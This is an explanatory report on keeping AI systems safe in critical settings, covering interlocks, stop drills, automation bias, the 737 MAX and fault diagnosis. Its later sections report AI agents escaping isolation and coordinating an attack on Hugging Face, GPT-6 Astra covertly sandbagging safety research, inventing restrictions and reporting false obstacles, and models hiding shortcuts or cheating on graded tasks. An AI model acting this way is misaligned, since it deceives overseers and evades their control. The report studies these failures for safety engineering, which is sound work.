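A guard needs a safe state to put the system in. A reactor can shut down, but in a water plant both too much chlorine and too little are dangerous. If the interlock cuts off the chlorine to prevent an overdose, it must also close the outlet, or germs can get through to the town. The town then relies on stored water, so if the tanks hold eight hours' supply, the operators have eight hours to fix the problem. A guard can't provide that time in a system with no store or backup, such as a car on a motorway.

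Some hazards are also too complicated for a simple rule. An employer could install a program that looks up every reference in the drafting assistant's letters and holds back any letter with a reference it can't find. This would catch an invented court ruling, but not a real ruling that supports the opposite of what the letter claims. A guard that catches the second error would have to understand law, and would probably be another language model with similar weaknesses.

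Even a rule that looks simple can be wrong. In May 1997 the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were struggling to recover from a series of stalls when their main flight displays went blank. The plane really was rolling faster than 40 degrees per second, but a monitor treated any roll that fast as evidence of a faulty data connection and triggered a reset. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor hadn't failed, because it did what its designers had specified. Proving that the software met its specification would therefore not have prevented the reset.

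Any guard can cause false trips like this. A guard that fails to act can leave the system no worse off than it would be without one, but a guard that acts needlessly creates a new hazard. Littlewood and Rushby therefore want designers to estimate how likely each kind of failure is and weigh it by its consequences. On the A340, the crew would have needed a few minutes to check a false fuel warning, so the designers could have used a more sensitive monitor.

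Frequent false trips also give staff a reason to switch the guard off. If the interlock closes the outlet every time muddy water confuses its sensor, someone will eventually bypass it during storms, when the AI is most likely to make a mistake. Suppose staff bypass it 5% of the time. The guard's probability of failure on demand rises from 0.005 to about 0.055, and the plant goes from one overdose in 20,000 years to one in about 1,800. If the AI's dangerous orders mostly come during storms, overdoses will be even more frequent. The company should record every trip and bypass and treat a rise in either as a fault in the guard's design, since disciplining the operators wouldn't improve the sensor.

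### Testing that the stop command works

People also need a tested way to stop the AI themselves. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders an AI agent to stop, then checks that it can no longer reach any system and that nothing it started is still running. The article recommends giving agents no access to systems until they pass.

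It also calls for testing agents as a team. In security tests in July 2026, OpenAI's agents got around the controls meant to isolate them and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators from the evaluation group METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Although these were research systems with reduced safeguards, stopping agents one at a time would have taught an organisation little about stopping 700 together.

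The stop should take away the AI's access to the equipment. A message asking the AI to stop works only if the AI obeys, so it isn't independent of the AI. At the water plant, the stop button should make the pump controller reject every command from the AI and switch to a preset dose.

Staff should press the stop button at awkward moments on a test bench, such as halfway through a change of dose or when the network is overloaded, and check that no delayed command reaches the pump afterwards. By the zero-failure rule, 300 successful stops in varied conditions would support a claim that the button fails less than once in 100 uses. The company should repeat the tests after every update to the AI or the controller, because a new connection between them may bypass the button.

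## Can human supervisors be relied on to catch AI errors?

A stop button helps only if an operator notices the problem and presses it in time. Risk calculations therefore treat the operator as a protective layer, like the interlock, with a probability of failure on demand. The water plant's risk budget was based on the assumption that operators miss 1 dangerous order in 10.

### What credit an operator gets

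Process-safety engineers commonly make the same assumption. *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety* gives a tenfold cut in risk as the most that engineers typically credit to a person's response to an alarm, and only under certain conditions. The person who responds can't be the one who caused the problem, and must be a trained operator with a clear alarm, written steps and enough time to correct it. The company also needs evidence that its operators respond in time.

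Some companies give alarms no credit for reducing risk, while others credit them with a hundredfold reduction, according to *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013). One reason for giving no credit, according to Process Improvement Institute's *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011), is that a site's human error rate is hard to measure. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats an alarm credited with more than a tenfold risk reduction as a full safety system that includes the operator.

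By the zero-failure rule, about 30 drills without a miss would support the tenfold credit at the water plant, and 300 would support a hundredfold credit. At one drill a week, 300 drills would take nearly six years. Operators who expect a drill will also probably do better than those who don't.

Process-safety practice gives credit for a person's response to an alarm. An employee who reads an AI drafting assistant's letters gets no alarm, because an invented court ruling looks like a real one. Process-safety practice therefore doesn't justify assuming that this employee catches nine errors in ten.

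### How often people accept wrong advice

Researchers first described automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, in aviation. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who explained it as a problem of attention in which people with several tasks tend to skip checking the automated system, especially when their workload is heavy. In a study cited in *Black Box Warning*, clinicians accepted a quarter of a computer's wrong diagnoses of an irregular heartbeat, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs.

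*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, even the most experienced group rated fewer than half correctly.

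Training people to use AI critically doesn't ensure that they catch its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. Those physicians scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for those with sound advice. The gap on the three altered cases was probably about twice as large, since the advice on the other three was the same for everyone. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice was worse than none. A simulated study of 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, found that wrong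 advice made people less accurate than they were unaided.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies et al., 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then could revise their answers after seeing the answer and sources from an LLM system called CORA. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But the study's counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and that the physician's final answer was right in only 31 of those. In 17 of the 92, the physician started with the right answer and gave it up. The physicians would have scored 87.5% by accepting every CORA answer, so their checking made the results slightly worse on average.

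CORA's mistakes were more persuasive when a source seemed to support them. Physicians who had the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when no source seemed to support CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when one did. These numbers are small, and physicians already leaning towards CORA's answer may have been more inclined to see support for it in the sources. Still, employers shouldn't assume that references in a draft make its errors easier to catch.

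Other professionals have similar trouble. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) tested 86 programmers on assertions, which are statements about what must be true at some point in a program. The programmers were about as confident in their judgements of wrong assertions as of right ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed AI ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in the ratings. Intelligence analysts have hardly any evidence on whether human oversight works. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) calls it the "most proposed and least evaluated" safeguard in their field.

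Supervisors do much better in some studies. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and pathologists did harm by adopting its error in 12 of those 120.

| Reviewers | Wrong AI outputs that got past them |
|---|---|
| Radiologists, least experienced | 80% |
| Radiologists, most experienced | 55% |
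| Physicians using CORA | 66% |
| Experts reviewing video ratings | 56% |
| Programmers judging assertions | 51% |
| Pathologists | at least 10% |

The figures aren't strictly comparable, since some of these people would also have been wrong without the AI. But only the pathologists came close to the one miss in ten that process engineers allow. Cardiologists also usually spotted the AI's invented findings in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*. However, the count of serious ones comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it may leave out some that they missed.

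### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. To make it fly like the older models, Boeing added MCAS, a program that pushed the nose down by tilting the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. MCAS was ordinary software, but like a supervised AI, it depended on human supervisors for its safety. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor read too high, MCAS would push the nose down unnecessarily and the pilots would have to stop it.

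Boeing classed this failure as "major" in normal flight. Following FAA guidance, it assumed that pilots would respond within 3 seconds, according to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report by Indonesia's accident investigators. If pilots couldn't be relied on, the failure would have been classed as hazardous or catastrophic, and the FAA's limit on its probability would have been 100 or 10,000 times stricter. Boeing was in effect giving pilots 10 to 1,000 times the credit that a chemical plant normally gives an operator. Because of the lower class, Boeing also didn't have to make MCAS compare the two sensors or carry out a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a table of the ways each part can fail and what happens next.

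Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, explains that the engineers moved the stabiliser but didn't simulate the sensor fault that would cause the movement. The test pilots therefore faced only one symptom, without the other alarms that a bad sensor sets off.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with an angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall that wasn't happening, and the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagreed. MCAS, an automated flight-control system, then pushed the nose down more than 20 times in one six-minute stretch. The captain pulled back within 2 seconds of the first push, much as Boeing had assumed. But he didn't use the switches that reverse the stabiliser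 until MCAS had moved it for 10 seconds, and neither pilot recognised the fault, though a standard procedure existed for it. After the captain handed over control, the first officer's corrections were too small, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

Another crew had landed the same aircraft safely with the same fault the day before. Even with a third pilot in the cockpit, who noticed that the plane was diving, they needed 3 minutes 40 seconds to understand the problem. Boeing's 3 seconds was a fair estimate of how fast pilots react to a heavy control column, but diagnosing the cause took this crew about 70 times as long.

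An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019 after a similar sensor failure, killing 157 people. That crew did switch off the automatic stabiliser movement, but the stabiliser was already badly out of position. Flight data suggest that they switched the automatic movement back on about half a minute before impact, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopia's investigators found that crews had lacked documentation of MCAS. The NTSB called that finding misleading because Boeing had sent the information to every MAX operator four months earlier. If the NTSB is right, providing the information was not enough to prevent the crash.

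The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert a pilot would face, and to develop tested methods for checking assumptions about pilots. A water company can apply the first point in its drills by simulating a broken sensor, with all the alarms that follow, without telling operators which fault to expect.

### Rare errors and lost skill

Supervisors of a more reliable system get less practice at catching its errors and have less reason to look for them. Boeing counted 25 false stall warnings, mostly from faulty angle sensors, in more than 240 million flight hours on 737s. At that rate, a pilot who flies 25,000 hours has about a 1 in 400 chance of getting one. If the AI at a water plant gives one dangerous order in ten years, each of five shift crews would face one every 50 years on average.

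When errors are rare, checking also starts to seem like a waste of time. If the drafting assistant makes one serious error in 1,000 drafts and an employee spends ten minutes checking each, the office pays for at least 167 hours of checking per error found. Suppose an upgrade cuts the assistant's errors from 1 in 100 drafts to 1 in 1,000, while the share that staff miss rises from 10% to 50%. The assistant then makes a tenth as many errors, but the rate of errors reaching clients only halves, from 1 in 1,000 drafts to 1 in 2,000.

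The trials provide little evidence about this effect, because most of them included errors far more often than a good system makes them. In the lung pathology trial, only about 2% of the AI's answers were wrong, and the pathologists did well. The rarity of errors may matter less when people have to examine the evidence anyway, as pathologists do with slides. However, the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions also had the mammograms in front of them.

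Long use of AI can also erode the skill that supervision depends on. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that after doctors began using AI in colonoscopy, they found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may explain part of the fall. In an experiment with logic puzzles, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found that people who had asked for AI help did worse once it was gone, while people who did more of the reasoning themselves improved more. Part of this difference may arise because weaker participants asked for more help, though the analysis tried to adjust for initial ability.

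At a plant like K-water's, where the AI sets the dose, the people expected to take over in a flood may not have set one by hand for years.

### What helps

Supervisors can commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. The physicians in Chanda's study did this, but when CORA was wrong, they still gave up about a third of their correct answers. Committing first probably helps, but the study had no group that saw CORA's answer first, so the size of the benefit is unknown. It also takes up most of the time that the AI saves, so the water company might ask operators to do it for only a sample of doses.

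Managers can plant known errors in an AI's output and count how many its supervisors catch. In *EduPanel*, experts caught 55% of the largest errors and 29% of the smallest, while objecting to 10% of correct outputs. They also rarely changed their own ratings, so spotting an error didn't always lead to action. This method measures the probability that a supervisor will miss an error, a figure almost no workplace has. The experiment didn't test whether planting errors also makes people more alert. The plant would have to keep test orders from reaching the pump.

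Operators could take turns running the plant by hand. Wu and colleagues' findings make this sensible, but none of these trials tested it.

**Confidence displays.** In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. Some also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light confidence signal for each case, based on ratings by three other LLMs. Those physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). This is the best-tested remedy of the four, but it works only if the three raters don't share the first model's mistake. An AI's own confidence is a poor substitute, since most agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested on airline tasks couldn't identify their own failures.

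Explaining the AI's advice to supervisors is a popular remedy, but the evidence for it is weak. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium* (2026), showing clinicians a visual explanation didn't remove the harm from biased advice. Adding a second AI as a reviewer isn't an easy fix either. A controlled study cited in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) found that AI-written code reviews helped expert developers find more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and saved no time.

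### Who should have the last word

Europe's aviation regulator, EASA (2026), tells other authorities that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It wants them to ask whether the person can realistically do what is expected of them in both normal and abnormal conditions. Boeing's analysis of MCAS would have been hard to defend on that point.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter rule. It told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that humans "must remain the sole decision-making authority" and cautioned against giving AI even limited authority in safety-critical work. Lion Air 610 partly supports this position, because if MCAS could only give advice, it would have responded to the bad sensor reading with another false warning. But sole authority does little to protect against bad advice. The physicians in these trials had the final say on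 every diagnosis, and many still approved the AI's mistake. An operator with final say over the chlorine dose also needs enough time to work out what is wrong and a source of information other than the AI.

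## When an AI system fails, can the fault be found and fixed?

A supervisor who catches a bad chlorine dose protects the town that day, but the fault stays in the system, and the next similar storm will trigger it again. Engineers in older industries use FMEA tables, fault trees and a newer method called STPA to work out how a system can fail, and a reporting cycle called FRACAS to make sure somebody follows up each failure. All of these are useful for AI, but most engineers who use them expect to find a broken part or a wrong line of code, and a learned model may have neither.

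### How older industries look for faults

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list how each part of a system can fail, why, what would happen next and how anyone would notice. Many teams then score severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. This can give a dangerous failure the same priority as a trivial one. A blocked sensor pipe that scores 10 for severity, 2 for frequency and 4 for detection gets 80, and so does a jammed office printer that scores 2, 10 and 4. American and German carmakers dropped the multiplied score from their joint handbook in 2019, and their engineers now look at severity first.

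Engineers usually consider one failure at a time in an FMEA, so they can miss accidents that take more than one. For those they draw a fault tree, starting with the harm, such as an overdose reaching the town, and working backwards through its causes. They join causes with AND where all of them must happen and with OR where any one is enough. At the water plant, an overdose reaches the town if the AI gives a dangerous order AND the operators miss the alarm AND the interlock fails. Using the earlier figures, that is 0.1 a year × 0.1 × 0.005, or one overdose in 20,000 years. If one sensor feeds the AI, the alarm and the interlock, "the sensor reads low" gets its own branch under an OR, because it can cause an overdose without any other failure.

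Some accidents happen even though every part works as designed. Nancy Leveson developed STPA (system-theoretic process analysis) to address these. Analysts draw the system as control loops, in which a controller sends commands, a process responds and sensors measure the result. For each command, they ask when giving or withholding it would be unsafe, and what would happen if it came too early, came too late or lasted too long. At the water plant, raising the dose is unsafe if the effect of the last increase hasn't yet reached the sensor. An FMEA of the pump, the sensor and the model might miss this hazard because each part can be working as designed.

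STPA suits AI because analysts can list the unsafe commands without knowing why a model would issue them. It doesn't produce probabilities, though, so the company would still need the fault tree for its risk budget.

In a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS), an operator reports a failure, an engineer looks for the cause, the company corrects it, and someone checks that the failure has stopped. The report stays open until that check succeeds. The process fails if operators don't report small failures, and the check is unreliable if nobody records how much the system ran. Pan and colleagues therefore want failure records to include exposure, such as miles, hours or the number of times an agent used a tool.

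### Four levels of AI failure

To adapt these methods to AI, Pan and colleagues sort failures into four levels.

| Level | What fails | Example with an office assistant | Typical controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical component | The model, its data or the software that runs it | It invents a court ruling | Checks of sources, monitoring for drift |
| 2. Operational loop | The cycle of choosing tools, checking results and stopping | It skips the step of looking the ruling up | Validators, rollback, referral to a person |
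| 3. Conduct | The agent's respect for its authority, or its honesty | It emails the letter to the client without approval | Minimal permissions, a separate gate for actions, kill switches |
| 4. Network and governance | The way several agents, or the people in charge, work together | One agent summarises a ruling for another and omits that a higher court overturned it | Independent checks, passing on original sources |

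The levels are useful mainly because they show who has to act. Retraining the model won't help if the fault is that a manager gave the assistant permission to send email. A serious incident can also involve every level. In the security tests where agents reached real systems, an agent found a route out of the test network (level 1), carried on past the intended limits (level 2) and affected systems it had no authority to touch (level 3), while the people running the test didn't supervise it closely enough (level 4). Closing the route would have fixed only the level 1 fault.

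Pan and colleagues' version of FMEA lists 12 failure modes, with the levels, typical causes, warning signs and controls for each. One is drift, and the water company could fill in that row like this.

| Column | General entry | Entry for the water plant |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | Drift | The AI underestimates how much chlorine the water uses up |
| Level | 1 | 1 |
| Causes | New users, sensors, policies or documents | A factory upstream starts to discharge ammonia, which uses up chlorine and which the plant doesn't measure |
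| Warning signs | Unusual inputs, errors on a fixed set of test cases, worse results while inputs look the same | Measured chlorine keeps falling below the AI's prediction while the other readings look normal |
| Controls | Monitoring, targeted retesting, cautious fallback | Daily comparison of predicted and measured chlorine, with a chemist setting the dose when the gap passes a limit |

Filling in the row shows that a fixed set of test cases wouldn't reveal the problem here. Ammonia changes the right answers, but the test cases still contain the old answers, so the AI would still pass. The published table has no column for severity, so the company should add one. Otherwise a weak dose and a slow reply would look equally urgent.

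### Debugging a learned system

Suppose the plant's AI sets the chlorine dose at half the correct level after a storm. The operators notice and start dosing by hand, and the company's engineers look for the fault.

Investigators first try to reproduce the failure by replaying the logged readings on a test bench. This works only if the log contains everything the AI received, along with the model's version and settings. A random forest like K-water's should then output the same bad dose every time, but an LLM may give a different reply each time. If the drafting assistant invents a reference in 2% of its replies to a certain request, the employer has to repeat the request about 150 times for a 95% chance of seeing it happen, and ten repeats would give only about an 18% chance.

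The engineers then test the model separately from the software and equipment around it. They check the logged readings against laboratory samples and feed the readings to a clean copy of the model. If the readings were right and the copy chooses the right dose, the fault is probably in the network or in the code that converts a dose into a pump speed. This works less well when the fault is in how two parts work together. Pan and colleagues cite studies of agents' activity records in which operators could undo the damage quickly but found it hard to tell what kind of fault had occurred and where.

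If the copy also chooses half the right dose, the engineers narrow down the cause by setting one reading at a time back to its normal value and checking whether the dose recovers. If only resetting the cloudiness corrects it, they have found the trigger. But the fault may need two unusual readings at once, and ten readings make 45 pairs. Some test combinations, such as a flood of perfectly clear water, are impossible in a real river, and the model's answers to those don't reveal much.

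A learned model has no faulty line of code to find, so the engineers look at the training data. They may find that it includes only three storms, or that a sensor was broken during one of them. They can test a suspicion by retraining the model without the suspect month, which might take minutes for a small dosing model. For an LLM, the same experiment could cost millions of dollars.

The cause may also seem unrelated to the failure. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Owain Evans and other researchers trained a model to write insecure code. The model then gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects, including telling a bored user to try expired medicines. An engineer who searched the training data for medical advice would have missed the cause.

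Once they have a likely cause, the engineers can add records of storms to the training data and retrain the model, or write a rule outside the model that hands control to an operator when the water gets too cloudy. The rule is quicker, and a colleague can read it. In April 2026, a Waymo car drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. Its software had recognised that the water might be too deep, but the car only slowed down. Waymo similarly responded with a restriction, and stopped serving roads with a high risk of flooding while it worked on a repair, according to HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*. Such a restriction can be too narrow. Waymo also restricted driving on freeways after its cars entered closed construction zones in Phoenix, but more of its cars then entered closed zones in the San Francisco Bay Area.

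Regression tests come next, because retraining can break behaviour that used to work. OpenAI improved one version of its GPT-6 Astra model so that it gave up on tasks less often. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same version was worse at staying within users' limits and at describing honestly what it had done. The tests caught these problems, and OpenAI cancelled the release.

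Randomness makes these tests harder to interpret. Suppose the drafting assistant fails 1% of requests at random, and the employer runs the same 1,000 stored requests before and after an update. About ten will fail each time, almost all of them different. The employer will see about ten "new" failures even if the update changed nothing, so it should compare the failure rates and rerun any serious case many times.

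A model can also pass a test built from an old failure without improving much elsewhere. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on a simulation of the attack on Hugging Face. Misbehaviour fell from 55.4% to zero in the simulation, but only by a factor of two or three in realistic work. The critic takes this as a sign that OpenAI treated the symptom. A two- or threefold improvement is still real, and a fix often helps most in the situation that prompted it, but the zero is a poor guide to how often Astra misbehaves in realistic work. For jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a sensible way to reduce this problem, which is to retest known jailbreaks and also search for new ones.

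Finally, the engineers watch for the failure to return. If the old model misjudged one storm in four, they need 11 storms without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate has fallen. At four storms a year, that takes nearly three years, but the company retrains the model every year, so it will have to rely mostly on replayed and simulated storms.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers have tried to replace some of this trial and error with interpretability, the study of a model's internal calculations. In 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing the steps by which an LLM reaches an answer. Its researchers said the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that analysing a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours. An employer trying to explain one bad letter therefore can't expect much help from it.

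In another, more encouraging Anthropic experiment that year, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded using the model's internals and training data. The fourth could only send the model requests, as an ordinary customer does, and failed. The researchers had planted the fault, and the teams knew there was something to find. The result still suggests that customers without access to a model's internals or training data are badly placed to diagnose it.

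Training-data attribution means trying to trace a behaviour to the examples or the stage of training that produced it. In *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, Google DeepMind researchers took a model trained only on general text and trained it further on the curated example answers normally used at the next stage. They report that most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour seems to come from these two stages, and that reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for good results, seems to matter less. They warn against assuming the same for other companies' models, and OpenAI had the opposite experience with GPT-6 Astra.

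In December, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduced a newer method that measures how much each pressure in reinforcement learning makes a trait more common. The method could eventually replace much of the guesswork, but its inventors have only just begun to use it.

The most convincing evidence of what caused a fault comes from introducing the suspected cause on purpose. Anthropic's researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of them faulty or impossible. Astral Codex Ten reports that the model often cheated on graded tasks but behaved normally elsewhere, unless the researchers made an ordinary request look like a graded test. The experiment shows that faulty tasks can cause cheating, and roughly how far the effect spreads, more clearly than inspecting the finished model could have.

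LLMs also write out their reasoning before they answer, and engineers read it for clues. But the UK AI Security Institute's *Preliminary investigation* describes two training runs that differed in whether they used a penalty to discourage the model from drifting away from its starting point. Both models learned to cheat. The model trained without the penalty wrote about cheating when it cheated, while the other's written reasoning didn't match what it did. Written reasoning can therefore offer clues, but engineers need to check it.

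Engineers hardly need any of this for a dosing model with a handful of inputs. They can plot the dose against each reading, prove that the model follows simple rules, and retrain it overnight. Ease of diagnosis is a much better reason than accuracy to prefer a small model for dangerous work.

### Five failures compared

Three AI companies and two operators of driverless cars have published, or had to publish, enough detail to compare how far their investigations got.

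| Case | What went wrong | Cause | Did the fix work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude gave worse answers | Three faults in the software that runs the models | Apparently yes |
| Google, 2026 | A model stopped mentioning shortcuts it took | A training penalty applied by mistake | A comparison run without the penalty didn't show the effect |
| OpenAI, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra did worse work on safety research | Unknown | No confirmed fix |
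| Cruise, 2023 | A car dragged a pedestrian | A misjudged collision and a bad rule for what to do next | Never shown in driverless passenger service |
| Waymo, 2025–26 | Cars passed stopped school buses | A software fault, with later cases unexplained | Violations continued |

Users began to complain about Claude in August 2025. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the trouble first looked like normal variation. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists three faults: the system sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code into some outputs, and too often selected poorer responses. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why the faults took so long to find. The misrouting affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first, until a routine change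 raised the figure to 16% in the worst hour. The third fault, in how words were selected, came and went with unrelated conditions, including whether engineers had their debugging tools switched on.

The three bugs that degraded Claude's performance were ordinary software faults, so Anthropic could undo the changes responsible, and retraining the model would not have fixed them. FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues* dates the first repairs to 2 and 4 September. One fault turned out to affect a second model and needed another repair on 12 September. Anthropic closed its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), on 17 September, but the routing repair did not reach customers of Amazon's Bedrock until the 18th. An employer that uses a model through another company's cloud should ask when fixes reach that cloud.

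*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts reached the model's written reasoning by mistake. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the answers rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46 for every 100 shortcuts it originally took.

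Google's evidence for the cause is a similar run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning and talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. One comparison between small runs isn't conclusive, but it is the right kind of evidence because Google changed the suspected cause and the effect changed too. Google also avoids training models against its monitors, according to a policy quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. The water company should likewise avoid rewarding its dosing model for setting off fewer alarms, because the model may learn doses that stay just below the alarm limit.

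OpenAI completed much of the same process but still couldn't identify the cause of GPT-6 Astra's abnormal behavior. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's findings, dates the discovery to 20 August 2026. One researcher's project had made no progress for days with Astra, then moved quickly with another model. OpenAI's report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, describes Astra abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. OpenAI's monitors didn't flag most of these sessions.

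To reproduce the problem, OpenAI's researchers built pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. They changed only the names, comments and documentation, so that one task looked like safety research and the other like work on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the capability version. GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no gap between the two.

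To narrow down the cause, they recalculated the six-point gap with some cases left out. It fell to five points without open refusals, to 4.7 without cases where Astra's reasoning included a decision to withhold help, and to 0.75 without any case where the reasoning showed even a brief ethical doubt. An instruction to be careful made the gap 50% larger. OpenAI's simplest explanation is that Astra is overcautious about work that looks risky, such as training models to evade monitors. But doubt may accompany the poor work without causing it, and a written doubt may not reflect what determines the model's behavior.

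IT之家 also describes how the researchers looked for the cause in training. The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning. One of the automatic graders used at that stage scored covert poor work higher than either open refusal or full effort, but OpenAI couldn't show that it caused the gap. Training on one dataset made models more likely to invent restrictions, but the dataset alone didn't explain Astra's behaviour. When the researchers subtracted the changes associated with that dataset from the finished model, the gap disappeared.

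OpenAI was right not to call the dataset the cause at that point, because a change can stop a problem without revealing what caused it, just as aspirin can stop a headache that a lack of aspirin didn't cause. The cause matters for the repair. If Astra is overcautious, OpenAI can teach it to refuse openly, but if something else drives the behaviour, the same training might only make that behaviour harder to see. OpenAI found no sign of a strategy to obstruct safety research, but couldn't rule out motives that didn't appear in Astra's reasoning. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports, according to OpenAI's safety documentation as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. That is a different measure, but it gives little reason to think the problem has gone.

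The Cruise crash was easier to explain. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and, as programmed, pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Engineers worked out the sequence within months from the car's records, and Cruise recalled 950 cars to change that response.

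The software had misjudged the collision, but its designers had also assumed that pulling over was safe. STPA is good at exposing such assumptions because analysts have to ask when "pull over" would be a dangerous command. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, and investigators can't explain an event they don't know about. Cruise never returned to driverless passenger service, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

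Waymo's case shows the risk of closing a fault report too soon. Its cars had passed stopped school buses with flashing lights, including 19 times in Austin by the school district's count. Waymo told NHTSA that it had updated every affected car by 17 November 2025, and it filed a recall in December. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the regulator has since reviewed the incidents it identified and found that most happened after 17 November. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix was adequate.

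NHTSA's count shows that the update didn't end the violations, but it doesn't prove that the update was useless. Suppose the count covers three school months before the update and nine after it, with the same amount of driving in each month. If the update had halved the rate of violations, 60% of them would still have come after it. NHTSA has kept the total secret, and outsiders can't calculate the rate without knowing the miles driven near school buses.

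Waymo says in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that it has improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but those months include the summer holidays, and illegal passes can go uncited. There may also be more than one cause. HeadTopics describes a car that stopped for a school bus in January and then drove on because a remote worker had wrongly confirmed that no children were present. Updating the driving software alone wouldn't prevent that. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, NHTSA now wants to identify the causes of the later incidents too.

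### Before the system goes back into service

The strongest evidence that engineers have found the cause of a failure is that they can switch the failure on and off. At the water plant, they should be able to reproduce the weak dose with the suspected fault present and get the right dose after removing only that fault. They should also know why their earlier tests missed the fault and whether the other plants have it. Then they have to run the regression tests and monitor the plant for a set number of storms or operating hours instead of calendar months, because a summer with few storms would barely test the fix.

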